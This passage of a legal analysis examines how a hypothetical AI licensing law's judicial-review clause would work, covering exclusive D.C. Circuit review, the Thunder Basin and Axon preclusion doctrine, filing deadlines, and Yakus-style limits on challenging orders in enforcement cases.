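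More often, judges work from sworn written statements. Amy Wildermuth and Lincoln Davies studied nearly 100 published appellate decisions in which someone disputed a petitioner's standing. In more than half, the parties had to create a new factual record in the court of appeals, and most of the time the court accepted the petitioner's evidence. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses. This shortcut does little harm for a question like whether a shutdown order has cost Pellworth money, but it would be a poor way to find out why officials acted.

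The TikTok case shows how much a court can decide on written evidence. Congress had named the company in the law itself, so there was no agency decision or administrative record. Both sides filed sworn declarations, and the government added classified material, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the law on the public filings alone. But TikTok's speech claim depended mainly on legal questions and on how much weight to give the government's assessment of the risks. A claim of retaliation against Pellworth would depend much more on what particular officials knew and intended.

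The specimen clause makes this harder. Part (c) confines the court to the administrative record, but a direct challenge to the Act may have no such record. Part (f) would keep a district court from holding a hearing, even if the D.C. Circuit wanted its help. Edwards wrote in TRAC that the court can fill gaps in the evidence by returning the case to the agency or appointing a special master. That is less convincing when the agency's motives are in dispute. In 1975, ACUS recommended that statutes that send informal agency decisions to a court of appeals let that court transfer a case to a district court when a factual issue requires a trial. The drafter could add such a transfer provision to part (a) and exempt transferred cases from the record rule in part (c).

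### One court or several

Whether licensing cases should start in a court of appeals depends partly on how many there will be. In 1975, ACUS recommended that review of informal decisions about individual companies generally begin in a district court. It made an exception for decisions that typically raise legal questions or have broad effects, seldom need a trial, and are either few in number or likely to be appealed anyway. Licensing decisions for a handful of the most capable models would probably qualify. If the law covered thousands of smaller systems, many disputes would concern one company's paperwork, and a single trial judge could settle them with less judicial time than three appellate judges. ACUS's 2024 recommendation favors direct appellate review, but it covers only rules.

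Mead similarly accepts direct review for rules that an agency adopts after public comment, because they affect many people and rarely require new evidence, but he thinks the case has not been made for agency decisions in general. One reason is that skipping the trial court saves time only when someone would have appealed, and he cites a study that found appeals in only 10.9 percent of federal cases. But that figure covers all kinds of cases. A frontier developer that lost a case over a model worth billions would almost certainly appeal, and so would the government if a judge put a model it considered dangerous back into service.

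Congress can go further and send every case to the same court of appeals. In 1982 ACUS advised Congress to keep exclusive review in the D.C. Circuit only where the need for authoritative rulings on national requirements outweighs the benefit of letting people choose a court. Nineteen members dissented from other parts of that recommendation, arguing that judges close to the people a decision affects are more likely to reach a just result. They were mostly concerned with land and environmental disputes in the West. Their argument has some force for a data center that strains a town's water supply, but little for a model that people use in every state.

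The e-cigarette cases show the value of uniformity. Six courts of appeals rejected challenges to the FDA's refusals to authorize products, but the Fifth Circuit upheld a challenge, so manufacturers had good reason to file there until the Supreme Court sided with the other six. If courts split similarly over AI, the office would have to write every order to satisfy the court with the loosest reading of the danger threshold, or accept that some models it considered dangerous would return to service.

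One drawback of exclusive review is that the three judges drawn for Pellworth's case could settle what the danger threshold means for every developer, because a published decision by one D.C. Circuit panel binds later panels. Only the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress could change that interpretation. There might be only a few licensing cases a year, and no other court of appeals could disagree, so the justices would lose a common sign that an issue needs their attention. Mead replies that the Supreme Court has corrected the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all patent appeals, without waiting for courts to disagree. That is somewhat reassuring, but the justices take few cases and could leave a doubtful ruling in place for years.

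Skipping the trial court also removes one judge's opinion from the process. The law professor William Ortman argues that this leads to more mistakes, because a trial judge may notice something that the appellate panel would miss. According to federal statistics, fewer than 9 percent of appeals in 2015 ended in a reversal, which suggests that the two levels seldom disagree. The statistics do not measure how often the trial judge's work helped the appellate judges get the answer right.

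Critics of specialized courts add that interest groups pay close attention to appointments when one court controls their field. Some scholars also consider the D.C. Circuit unusually reluctant to question agencies' scientific judgments. That reluctance would matter most to a developer in a dispute over test results, where part (c) already requires deference.

Judge Gregg Costa has proposed a compromise for challenges to national policies, in which a random draw would choose the court of appeals that supplies the three judges. In AI licensing cases, the draw would stop developers from choosing a friendly court, and over time several courts would consider the same statute. However, those courts could again interpret the statute differently, and some cases would go to judges with little experience of administrative law. The draw would also have to be quick, because in a shutdown case the model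 is already off. The D.C. Circuit is the safer choice for shutdown cases, provided the clause also sets a deadline for the court's decision.

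## Which claims escape the exclusive court: from Thunder Basin to Axon

Part (a) sends every challenge to the D.C. Circuit, but Pellworth might prefer a trial judge in Denver who could hear witnesses. To get one, it would have to show that its claim falls outside the D.C. Circuit's exclusive jurisdiction. Litigants have made this kind of argument for decades, mostly under statutes less explicit than part (a). Those statutes name a court for appeals from an agency's orders but do not specify whether another court may hear a related claim first.

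Courts resolve that silence in two steps. They first decide whether the special procedure displaces ordinary lawsuits by implied preclusion. If it does, they ask whether the particular claim is the type Congress meant to send through that procedure. The test comes from *Thunder Basin* (1994), a dispute about a coal mine. Its best-known recent use is the Supreme Court's decision in *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC* (2023), which let two targets of agency enforcement go straight to a trial court.

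### The coal mine case

The Thunder Basin Coal Company ran a mine in Wyoming with about 500 workers and no union. In 1990 the workers chose two employees of the United Mine Workers as their safety representatives, which gave the two a right to accompany federal inspectors. Federal rules required the company to post their names. The company thought this would help the union organize the mine, so it asked a district court to forbid enforcement of the rules. The trial judge granted an injunction, but the court of appeals held that the district court had no power to hear the case. In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the court of appeals.

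Under the Mine Act of 1977, a company contests a citation before an independent commission and then in a court of appeals. The Act does not mention lawsuits filed before any enforcement, but the justices in Thunder Basin found it "fairly discernible" that Congress meant to bar them, because the commission's procedure covered every violation and only the Secretary of Labor had an express right to sue in district court. Most of the justices also relied on the Act's history. Under an earlier law, companies could contest their fines again from the start in district court, and many fines went uncollected. In 1972 a dam at a mine in Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, broke and killed 125 people. The government had assessed more than $1.5 million in penalties against that mine, and the operator had paid none of it.

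The Court then asked whether the company's own claims belonged in that procedure. Later decisions have turned its discussion into three questions, known as the Thunder Basin factors:

- Would keeping the claim out of district court deprive it of all meaningful judicial review?
- Is the claim "wholly collateral" to the review procedure, meaning separate from what the agency decides in its ordinary cases?
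- Does the claim lie outside the agency's expertise?

Each "yes" favors an ordinary lawsuit, but the answers for the coal company were mostly "no". The commission routinely handled questions like who may accompany a mine inspector, and it had recently rejected the same argument from another company. The coal company also claimed that the procedure was unconstitutional because it forced the company to choose between obeying an unlawful rule and risking fines of up to $5,000 a day. The commission had no special knowledge of the Constitution, but a court of appeals could consider that claim later.

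The justices thought the company could bear the wait because it would not have to pay a fine until the commission and the court of appeals had finished, and both could suspend most orders in the meantime. The other company, which had also refused to post a name, had been fined a total of $300. Under part (d), Pellworth could not expect the same protection while it waited. The government could cite Thunder Basin to defend the choice of court, but the case supports the ban on stays much less.

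### Claims that had to wait

Elgin v. Department of the Treasury (2012) shows that a constitutional claim can belong in the agency's procedure even if the agency cannot grant it. The government fired Michael Elgin because he had never registered for the military draft. He sued in district court, arguing that the draft law discriminated by sex because it did not apply to women. Congress had given federal employees a different route, through the Merit Systems Protection Board and then the Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court considered this meaningful review because the Federal Circuit could strike down the draft law, even if the Board could not. Elgin was also contesting a dismissal, a type of dispute the Board routinely decides. The Board might have reinstated him on employment-law grounds, which would have made it unnecessary to decide the constitutional question.

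Shalala v. Illinois Council on Long Term Care (2000) involved an express clause. The Medicare statute borrows a provision from the Social Security Act that bars people from using 28 U.S.C. § 1331, the usual basis for a federal lawsuit, to recover on claims arising under the program. An association of nursing homes sued under § 1331, arguing among other things that the rules for punishing substandard homes were unconstitutionally vague. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the homes had to go through Medicare's own hearings first, though it accepted that the delay would hurt some of them. It left an exception for cases where the provision would mean no review at all.

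Both rulings count against a developer that only wants a faster or friendlier court. Elgin could have won his job back with pay in the end, and a nursing home could have had its penalty lifted. Waiting was expensive, but a court could still undo most of the harm.

### Claims that went straight to a trial court

The Supreme Court decided McNary v. Haitian Refugee Center (1991) before Thunder Basin, and based its decision largely on the words of the statute. A 1986 law offered legal status to certain farm workers but barred courts from reviewing "a determination respecting an application", except when reviewing an order expelling the applicant. A refugee center and a group of rejected applicants sued over how the immigration service ran its interviews. They said it did not provide competent interpreters or let applicants answer the evidence against them.

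The Supreme Court allowed the suit. It read "a determination" to mean the decision on one application, so the bar did not cover a practice that affected thousands of applications. The justices added that most applicants could reach a court only by surrendering for deportation, and that the file from one interview would contain little evidence of a general practice. Pellworth could use this reasoning if it joined other developers in challenging a policy of withholding test results from every applicant.

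In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (*Free Enterprise*, 2010), the Supreme Court considered a challenge to an agency's existence. The Board regulates accounting firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When it began investigating one firm, the firm sued in district court, arguing that the Board's members were unconstitutionally shielded from presidential control. Only the SEC could remove them, and only for good cause, and the SEC's commissioners were themselves protected from removal by the President.

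The statute provided court review only for the SEC's decisions, and some of the Board's actions never reached the SEC. The government suggested that the firm incur a sanction and then appeal it. The justices replied that a person should not have to be punished to test whether a law is valid. The firm objected to the Board's existence, not its auditing standards, so the claim was also collateral and outside the SEC's expertise.

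Axon combined two similar cases. In the first, the SEC accused Michelle Cochran, an accountant, of failing to follow auditing standards. According to the full Fifth Circuit, an administrative law judge, an agency official who conducts hearings much as a trial judge does, fined her $22,500 and banned her from practicing before the SEC for five years. The Supreme Court then ruled in Lucia v. SEC (2018) that the SEC had not properly appointed such judges. The SEC ordered a new hearing before a properly appointed judge, and Cochran sued to stop it. In the second case, Axon Enterprise, which makes police equipment, sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) while the agency was challenging Axon's purchase of its closest competitor. Cochran and Axon both argued that administrative law judges had too much protection from removal. Axon also argued that the FTC could not lawfully act as prosecutor and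 judge in the same case.

The government had a good argument that Cochran and Axon should wait. Unlike the accounting firm, they were already in proceedings that would end in a decision they could appeal. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for eight justices, agreed that a court of appeals would eventually hear their constitutional claims, but concluded that this would be too late. The Supreme Court described their harm as a "here-and-now injury" from having to appear before an illegitimate decision-maker. Axon would suffer it even if it won before the FTC. A court of appeals could cancel an order, but it could not undo the hearing. Kagan compared this to an official's immunity from trial, which is worth nothing if a court recognizes it only after the trial.

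The other factors were easier to decide. The claims had nothing to do with auditing or mergers, and she wrote that the FTC knows a good deal about competition policy "but nothing special about the separation of powers."

Cochran and Axon could sue at once because they said the agencies were acting unconstitutionally in all or much of their work. Kagan's opinion did not cover objections to a particular fine or dismissal, or to the common procedures agencies use to decide on one. The cost and disruption of a long agency proceeding still do not justify going to court early.

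### Two justices who wanted more

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in Axon but wrote separately that he would abandon the Thunder Basin factors. He argued that § 1331 is enough to give district courts jurisdiction, and that judges may not take it away by guessing at what Congress intended but did not say. Cochran had no final SEC order to appeal, so on his reading the provision for appealing final orders did not apply to her.

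He also complained that nobody knows what happens when the factors conflict. His most persuasive point is that Cochran spent more than four years litigating which court should hear her claim, without any judge ruling on whether she was right. She did eventually get to a trial court under the factors, but for a company with one licensed model, four years of argument about jurisdiction could be as bad as losing.

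Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but raised a more basic doubt about agency-first systems in a separate opinion that no other justice joined. In these systems, the agency finds the facts, and a court must usually accept them if enough evidence supports them. Thomas thinks the Constitution probably requires a court to decide the whole case, including the facts, when the government threatens someone's life, liberty or property. When only a privilege is at stake, he thinks Congress can probably bar court review altogether. If other justices adopted his view, courts might treat Pellworth's two cases differently. The shutdown order stops the company from using something it already owns, while the government would describe the license as a privilege that Pellworth never had.

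### Getting an injunction

Axon settled which court could hear the two claims, but it did not order any judge to stop the agency proceedings. To stop them, a challenger usually needs a preliminary injunction, and the judge will ask whether the challenger would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment cannot repair. Challengers argue that an unconstitutional proceeding is irreparable harm by definition, because the Supreme Court has said that such a proceeding cannot be undone.

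The Tenth Circuit rejected that argument in Leachco v. Consumer Product Safety Commission (2024). The commission had brought an administrative case over Leachco's infant loungers, and the company objected to the removal protections of the commissioners and their administrative law judge. The court read Axon as deciding only jurisdiction and upheld the denial of an injunction. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar result that year in a labor case, YAPP USA v. NLRB. It relied on Collins v. Yellen (2021), in which the Supreme Court said that people challenging an official's past actions must show that an unlawful removal protection harmed them.

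The Fifth Circuit disagreed in Space Exploration Technologies v. NLRB (2025). It upheld injunctions that stopped labor proceedings against SpaceX and two other employers, without requiring the employers to show that the removal protections had changed anything in their cases. The Fifth Circuit's approach fits better with Kagan's description of the injury, which did not depend on the hearing's outcome. The Tenth Circuit's approach is easier to reconcile with the normal rule that an injunction requires proof of real harm.

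This split would matter a great deal to Pellworth because Denver is in the Tenth Circuit and Texas is in the Fifth. Under an ordinary venue rule, the company would try hard to sue in Texas, but part (a) removes that choice.

A challenger that wins completely might still have to go before the agency. In Free Enterprise Fund, the Supreme Court struck out the Board members' extra protection from removal but let the Board continue. Pellworth could similarly prove that the licensing office's judges were too independent and still face a hearing before the same judges, whom the President could then dismiss more easily.

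### An agency that has stopped functioning

Implied preclusion assumes that the agency will perform its review role. The Fourth Circuit's *Natl Assn of Immigration Judges v. Sirce Owen* (2025) raised the question of what happens when that is in doubt. A 2021 policy required immigration judges, who are Justice Department employees, to get permission before speaking publicly about their official work. Their association sued in district court, arguing that the policy violated the First Amendment. The trial judge dismissed the case because *Elgin* had held that federal employees must use the Merit Systems Protection Board procedure.

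The appellate panel agreed that the speech claim was the type that belonged in that procedure. But by June 2025 the President had removed two members of the Board, which left it unable to decide cases. He had also removed the Special Counsel, who investigates employees' complaints and can take them to the Board. The panel reasoned that Congress had closed the district courts to federal employees on the understanding that the Board and the Special Counsel would be working and independent. It told the trial judge to find out whether they still were.

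The association had not made that argument. The full Fourth Circuit voted 9–6 in November not to rehear the case (*National Association of Immigration Judges v. Sirce E. Owen*, 2025). Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, one of the nine, thought the panel was wrong. He wrote that Congress should repair a statute that no longer works, and that a "functionality" test would let judges supervise both other branches. Judge Stephanie Thacker defended the panel. She argued that without its ruling the immigration judges would have no meaningful way to press their constitutional claims, and that courts should not make them wait in the hope that Congress might act.

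The government asked the Supreme Court to pause the ruling, but the justices refused because it had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, Amy Howe reported for SCOTUSblog. Five months later, the justices reversed the Fourth Circuit without hearing argument, in an opinion published with the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for May 26. They reversed on procedural grounds, because the panel had decided the case on a theory that neither side had raised and had not given the parties a chance to respond. The Court also declined to hear the association's appeal.

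Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, went on to reject the theory itself. He wrote that the President's removals did not change the statute's meaning and that only Congress could amend it. The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *Justice Barrett's Vote in Margolin*, regards her vote as an ominous sign for other disputes over special review procedures, because she often casts the deciding vote. He may be right, but the other seven justices took no position on the theory, so a litigant who raises it properly could still win.

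The danger for an AI licensing law depends on how much of the review happens inside the agency. Suppose Congress created an appeal board that had to hear Pellworth's case before any court could, and the board's seats were empty. On Thomas's view, Pellworth might have to keep its model switched off until the President nominated new members and the Senate confirmed them. Judges should not have to guess what Congress would have wanted, and the drafter can prevent this by letting a developer go to court if the board lacks a quorum or has not ruled within, say, 30 days. Part (a) avoids this problem because it requires no internal appeal.

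### Pellworth's claims under two designs

The table compares two versions of the licensing law. In the hearing-first version, Pellworth must contest a decision at a hearing inside the office before it can petition the D.C. Circuit. The statute does not mention other courts, so a judge would apply the Thunder Basin factors. The last column applies part (a) instead.

| Pellworth's claim | Could a later ruling repair the harm? | Separate from the office's usual work? | Outside its expertise? | Hearing-first version | Part (a) |
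|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office misread the test results | Mostly; the model can return, but lost revenue cannot | No | No | Hearing, then D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
| The Act does not cover this model | Mostly | No | Partly; the legal question may depend on technical facts | Hearing, then D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
| The shutdown order punished the company's speech | Partly; the court can lift the order but cannot restore lost months | No, because the claim attacks one order | Yes, though the office can decide related facts | Probably hearing, then D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
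| The official hearing the case has unlawful protection from removal | No | Yes | Yes | District court | D.C. Circuit once there is an order; disputed before then |
| The office unlawfully appointed that official | Disputed; a court can order a new hearing | Yes | Yes | Probably district court | D.C. Circuit once there is an order; disputed before then |
| The Act's danger threshold is too vague (filed before any order) | Usually, if Pellworth can later contest a refusal | Partly | Yes | Probably hearing, then D.C. Circuit | Probably D.C. Circuit |

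Pellworth's lawyers might present the coverage claim as structural, arguing that if the Act does not cover the model, the office has no authority over Pellworth and even the hearing is illegitimate. That argument resembles the one in Axon, but almost any dispute about an agency's powers can be framed this way. Unlike Cochran and Axon, who challenged the agencies' structure, Pellworth would be challenging how the office read its statute in one case. The Fourth Circuit has warned that litigants cannot avoid an agency procedure just by calling their claim structural.

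The speech claim is harder. Pellworth would argue that every day of a retaliatory shutdown discourages it and other developers from criticizing the government, and that a ruling next year cannot remedy the speech they withheld. The immigration judges made a similar argument about their own withheld speech. The Fourth Circuit answered that the injury in Axon came from the agency's structure, while the judges were challenging a specific policy. The Supreme Court reversed on other grounds and did not rule on that answer. Pellworth's facts would be stronger in one respect, because it would already have been punished. But that punishment is an order, which courts of appeals routinely review.

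A bad appointment is easier to repair than an unlawful protection from removal. After Lucia, the SEC gave Cochran a new hearing before a properly appointed judge, and the government would tell Pellworth to expect the same. Pellworth would reply that it should not have to go through the first hearing, an argument close to the one that persuaded the Court in Axon. Pellworth would probably win this point. The government might have a stronger argument that Pellworth started the process itself by applying for a license, whereas the agencies had brought charges against Cochran and Axon. But the Act forbids training without a license, so Pellworth had to apply in order to train.

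The vagueness claim looks most like the one in Thunder Basin, because Pellworth wants a ruling before the office has taken any action against the company. If Pellworth can apply, be refused and then argue that the threshold is too vague, a judge will probably require it to take that route. The answer could change if the only way to test the threshold were to train without a license and risk prison. In Free Enterprise Fund, the Court refused to make the accounting firm break a rule and accept a sanction to get into court.

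### What part (a) changes

Courts use the Thunder Basin factors to work out what Congress meant when a statute is not explicit, but part (a) is explicit. In Axon, the Supreme Court took for granted that Congress can displace the district courts "in so many words", and Justice Gorsuch, the factors' harshest critic, agreed. He cited as examples the Social Security provision from the nursing-home case and a banking law that, with some exceptions, forbids courts to interfere with regulators' orders or the proceedings that lead to them.

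The Fifth Circuit applied that banking law in Burgess v. Whang (2025). A former bank executive had persuaded a district judge to stop a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proceeding on constitutional grounds. The appeals court held that the judge had no jurisdiction to stop it, despite Axon. The same appeals court had let SpaceX stop its labor proceeding, which suggests that an express clause can make a big difference.

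Part (a) is also easier to defend than the banking law, because it does not require anyone to finish an agency hearing before going to court. The injury in Axon came from that wait, but Pellworth can bring a structural claim to the D.C. Circuit as soon as it has an order. That court can decide constitutional questions without a trial court's help, as it did for TikTok, so Axon would make no difference to most of the claims in the table.

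Axon could still matter for claims that part (a) does not clearly cover. Part (a) covers challenges to "this Act" and to "an order", and some structural claims challenge neither. The removal protections that Cochran attacked came from a general civil-service law, not from the securities statute she had allegedly violated. If the licensing office used administrative law judges with the same protections, Pellworth could sue before any order existed and say that it was challenging the civil-service law. The government would answer that the licensing Act puts those judges in charge of the hearing, so an attack on their authority is an attack on the Act. If a district judge agreed with Pellworth, part (a) would not expressly govern the claim. The judge would then apply the Thunder Basin factors, and under Axon those factors would strongly favor letting the case proceed. A challenge to a general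 practice, like the one in McNary, could also fall outside part (a).

The government would fall back on part (f), which forbids courts to review "any other action under this Act". Pellworth could borrow an answer from a footnote by Gorsuch, who thought that starting a proceeding was not "agency action" as the APA defines it, a point the majority did not address. If part (f) did apply, no court could consider the claim until the hearing was over, and the parties would dispute whether Congress may bar constitutional claims. Even then, a district court might keep a small role. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in footnotes to Thunder Basin that a district court can always decide whether a bar on review is unconstitutional.

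A drafter can prevent most of this by adding a phrase to part (a), so that it covers every challenge to the Act, to an order, "or to the lawfulness of the office, its officials or its practices, whether or not the office has issued an order". Part (b) would need a matching change, because its deadline is written for challenges that arise from an order. With those changes, Pellworth could take a structural claim to the D.C. Circuit on the day its hearing was announced. Part (d) would not stop the court from halting the hearing, since it forbids only the suspension of orders.

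The harder case is a law that expressly requires a hearing inside the agency first, even for constitutional claims. Illinois Council suggests that courts would enforce it for disputes about risk findings and probably for most constitutional objections to a particular order. Structural claims are different because, under the reasoning in Axon, a later appeal cannot repair the injury. Axon did not decide whether Congress may expressly require a developer to wait anyway, because the statutes in that case had no such requirement. The government could rely on Burgess, but a developer would have a serious argument that the requirement denies its structural claim effective review.

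The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by letting other courts hear challenges to the Secretary's structure or authority, but this could lead to parallel suits in several places. Legislators who want both an internal hearing and a single court could instead let structural claims skip the hearing and go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

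## Filing deadlines and later challenges in enforcement cases

Missing part (b)'s 30-day deadline would have serious consequences for Pellworth, because under part (e) a court that later fines or convicts the company for disobeying an order may not consider whether the order was valid. If the license denial reached Pellworth on March 7, 2028, and the shutdown order on May 10, its petitions would be due on April 6 and June 9.

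### How long a developer has to sue

If the Act set no deadline, the six-year default for APA suits would apply. Congress can set a different deadline for a particular kind of case, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. The Clean Water Act, for example, allows 120 days for certain challenges.

The six years can also start long after an agency issues a rule. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018. In 2021 it joined a lawsuit against a 2011 Federal Reserve regulation on the fees that merchants pay when customers use debit cards. The lower courts held that the time to sue had run out in 2017, before the truck stop opened. The Supreme Court disagreed, by six votes to three, in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024). The default period begins when the right to sue "first accrues", and the Court held that a company has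 no right to sue under the APA until the agency's action injures it. Corner Post therefore had six years from its own injury.

Under that rule, a developer founded in 2040 could challenge a danger threshold that the licensing office adopted in 2028. Congress can prevent this by counting the deadline from the agency's decision instead. The Hobbs Act gives challengers 60 days from the entry of an order, even if the order does not harm them until later.

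Thirty days is shorter than the deadlines in some other federal laws. The Clean Air Act generally allows 60 days, and the Superfund law on toxic waste sites allows 90, as the TikTok law did for challenges to official actions. Pellworth could still meet a 30-day deadline, because a petition is a short document. A constitutional objection to the length alone would probably fail. In a 1944 footnote, the Supreme Court listed deadlines of 10, 18 and 20 days that it had accepted for people who had to seek relief from an agency before going to court.

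Part (b) starts the filing period on the day a person receives notice, which is more generous than the Hobbs Act. A company that had not received notice of an order could still petition years later. A drafter who wants every order to become final on a fixed date could write "within 30 days after the office issues the order", but then a company founded after those 30 days could never petition.

### When a court can excuse a late petition

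Stuart Harrow, a Defense Department employee, contested a six-day furlough before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Board ruled against him in 2022 but sent its decision to an old email address. By the time he learned of the decision, his 60 days to petition the Federal Circuit had passed. The court dismissed his case because it considered the deadline jurisdictional, meaning it could not hear a late petition whatever the reason for the delay.

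In Harrow v. Department of Defense (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a filing deadline is jurisdictional only if Congress clearly makes it so, and that telling people to file within 60 days is not enough. Riley v. Bondi (2025) took the same approach to an immigration law under which a petition "must be filed not later than 30 days" after a deportation order. Part (b) uses similar words, so its deadline is probably not jurisdictional either.

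The D.C. Circuit can therefore hear the case if the government overlooks Pellworth's lateness or decides not to object. If the government does object, Pellworth needs an excuse. Courts sometimes suspend a deadline, which is called equitable tolling, for someone who pursued the case diligently but could not file on time because of extraordinary circumstances. A lawyer's calendar mistake is normally not enough, but a written statement from an official that the office was withdrawing the order might be. Even then, the government could cite a rule of appellate procedure that forbids courts of appeals to extend the time for these petitions unless a law specifically allows it. The Court in Harrow did not decide whether tolling was available under the statute in that case.

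Riley also lost an argument about when his 30-day filing period began. He petitioned promptly after an immigration appeals board refused him protection from torture, but five justices counted the 30 days from his deportation order, issued more than a year earlier.

Pellworth could face the same problem. Suppose it asks the office on May 20 to reconsider the shutdown order, and the office refuses on July 1. The refusal is neither a license denial nor a shutdown order, so the government would argue that the filing period began on May 10 and that a July petition is late. But a petition filed in May could be dismissed as premature, as the D.C. Circuit normally does while the same party is asking the agency to reconsider. Part (b) should say that a timely request for reconsideration stops the filing period from running until the office answers.

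If Congress wanted no exceptions to the deadline, it could add this sentence: "The court has no jurisdiction over a petition filed after that period." Under a similar provision in tax law, the Tax Court has "no jurisdiction" to stop the collection of certain disputed taxes unless the taxpayer filed a timely petition. The sentence would add little to an AI licensing law because few developers will file late. It would also force judges to dismiss a late case that both sides wanted decided, even if no one noticed the missed deadline until after argument.

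### The price of beef

The government's best authority for part (e) is *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a criminal case about wholesale meat. Congress passed the Emergency Price Control Act in January 1942 to hold down wartime inflation. The Act created a Price Administrator, who could set maximum prices that he judged "generally fair and equitable".

Anyone subject to a price regulation had 60 days to file a protest with the Administrator. If he rejected it, the objector had 30 days to go to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court of federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. That court could not suspend a regulation while it considered the case. If it struck one down, its judgment had no effect for 30 days, or until the Supreme Court finished with the case. The Act forbade every other court to "consider the validity" of a regulation.

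The system was hard on small meat dealers. Conde and Greve (2019), in *Yakus and the Administrative State*, recount that the Administrator's office capped the price of beef but not of live cattle, so the dealers' costs kept rising while their prices could not. Albert Yakus, president of the Brighton Packing Company in Boston, never protested against the revised beef regulation issued on December 10, 1942. On February 24, 1943, about two weeks after the deadline for protests, a grand jury indicted him for selling beef above the maximum price. The trial judge excluded evidence that the regulation forced wholesalers to sell at a loss, and the jury convicted Yakus.

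The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, 6–3. Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that Congress may have one court decide whether a regulation is valid and another decide whether someone broke it, as long as people get a fair chance to be heard in the first court. Yakus had passed up that chance, and nothing in the Act had required him to keep selling beef. Stone also accepted the ban on interim relief. He reasoned that because judges may refuse an injunction that would harm the public, Congress could make the same choice for them in wartime, when the harm from delayed price control would be "beyond repair".

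The Court did not decide whether a defendant could argue that a regulation was unconstitutional on its face, or whether the government could convict someone who was still diligently pursuing a protest. Defendants could still argue at trial that the Act itself was unconstitutional.

Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, called review by the Emergency Court "a solemn farce". He had found reports of 31 cases there, 28 of which the court had dismissed. Justice Wiley Rutledge, joined by Justice Frank Murphy, accepted the special court and even the ban on interim relief. He objected that Congress, though it may keep a case away from a court, may not give the court a prosecution and tell it to ignore the Constitution. He imagined a regulation that set a lower maximum price for merchants of one religion. On the government's broadest argument, a judge would have to convict a merchant of that religion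 who charged the higher price and had missed the deadline for protests. Rutledge also thought the Act split a criminal trial in two and left a crucial part to a civil proceeding conducted mostly on paper.

According to Conde and Greve, the dealers who did protest waited more than two years for a judgment, partly because the Administrator's office kept asking for more evidence. The regulation stayed in force all that time, and Yakus went to jail. About three months after the Yakus decision, Congress amended the Act to drop the 60-day limit on protests and to let a defendant with a good excuse for not protesting earlier challenge the regulation in the Emergency Court during the prosecution.

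### Two peacetime limits

Congress later wrote similar bars into environmental laws. In the 1970s, prosecutors charged the Adamo Wrecking Company with breaking a Clean Air Act rule on asbestos while demolishing a building in Detroit. The Act did not let courts review an "emission standard" in an enforcement case. In Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the company could still argue that the rule was not an emission standard. The majority agreed with the company because the rule told workers how to handle asbestos and set no limit on emissions. Justice Lewis Powell added that it was unrealistic to expect small contractors to follow the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. He suggested that Yakus might apply only in wartime.

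Pellworth could make the same argument as the company. Part (e) protects only orders "under this Act". If the Act covered only models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, Pellworth could say that an order against a smaller model was not an order under the Act. That would be a good argument if the model was plainly too small, but it would not work for an ordinary dispute about test results, because if it did, part (e) would bar no challenges.

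In United States v. Mendoza-Lopez (1987), the deportation orders applied to particular people, as a shutdown order usually would. The government deported two Mexican men after a group hearing where the immigration judge did not properly explain their options, and they gave up their appeals without understanding the choice. When they came back, the government prosecuted them for illegal reentry. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that prosecutors could not use the deportation orders to prove the crime, because flaws in the hearing had kept the men from having any court review those orders. The majority described Yakus as a wartime case about general regulations, in which another court had been available.

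This ruling would help Pellworth only if the office had kept it from seeking review in the D.C. Circuit, for instance by refusing to release the text of a classified order. A company that had lawyers, received an order and let 30 days pass would struggle to show that its situation was like that of the two men.

### What Congress must say to bar the defense

The price-control and clean-air laws expressly kept courts from reviewing an agency's decision in an enforcement case. The Hobbs Act is less clear because it gives the courts of appeals exclusive jurisdiction to "determine the validity" of certain orders but does not mention enforcement. In PDR Network v. Carlton & Harris Chiropractic (2019), the Supreme Court did not decide whether the Act bars such review. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider, among other things, whether PDR Network had had an adequate chance to challenge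 the FCC's order earlier. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for himself and three other justices, would have let the company contest the FCC's interpretation.

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), a clinic had sued a healthcare company over unwanted fax advertisements. During the lawsuit, the FCC ruled that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge treated that ruling as binding, and the clinic's class action shrank to 12 faxes and $6,000. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court, held that the judge should have interpreted the law independently, with appropriate respect for the FCC's view.

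Under McLaughlin, a party in an enforcement case, which can include a private lawsuit, may by default argue that the agency misread the law unless Congress has clearly barred that argument. Assigning early challenges to one court is not enough to bar it. The Supreme Court cited the Clean Water Act as an example of wording that is enough, because it rules out review "in any civil or criminal proceeding for enforcement". Congress can also expressly preserve the argument, as it did in the Toxic Substances Control Act.

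| Law | Time to file | Clock starts | Can a defendant argue invalidity later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for APA suits | Six years | When the agency's action injures the plaintiff | Usually |
| Emergency Price Control Act (as first passed) | 60 days to protest, then 30 days to go to court | Issue of the regulation; then denial of the protest | No |
| Hobbs Act | 60 days | Entry of the order | Yes, under McLaughlin |
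| Toxic Substances Control Act | 60 days | Issue of the rule | Yes |
| Clean Air Act | Generally 60 days | Publication of the agency's action | No |
| Superfund law | 90 days | Issue of the regulation | No |
| Clean Water Act | Generally 120 days | The agency's action | No |
| Specimen clause | 30 days | Notice to the person filing | No |

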